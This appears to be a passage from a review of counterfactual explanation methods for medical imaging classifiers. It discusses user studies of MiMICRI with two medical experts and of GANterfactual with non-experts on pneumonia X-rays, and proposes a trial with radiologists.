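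The closest test with medical experts was of a different method, MiMICRI, which lets a user replace anatomical parts of a heart scan, such as the left ventricle's muscle, with the same parts from other patients. Doctors expect this muscle to be thicker in people with high blood pressure, so they can check whether a thinner one lowers the model's prediction. Two medical experts found it helpful for comparing the model with known medical facts, but doubted that some of the combined hearts were clinically plausible, because the parts of a heart depend on each other. Two people are too few to show how clinicians in general would respond, but their doubt applies even more to an edited rectangle that follows no anatomical boundary.

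Mertes and colleagues tested GANterfactual on people without medical training, using chest X-rays and a pneumonia classifier. The generated images gave participants a better understanding of the classifier, and more satisfaction and trust, than saliency maps from LIME and LRP did. The researchers chose non-experts because they have to rely entirely on the explanation. Radiologists can also examine the scan, so the result may not apply to them. More trust is also not always an improvement, particularly when the classifier has missed a tumour. A more useful trial would give radiologists the classifier's negative results with and without the edited images, and count the missed tumours they found and the healthy patients they sent for unnecessary tests.
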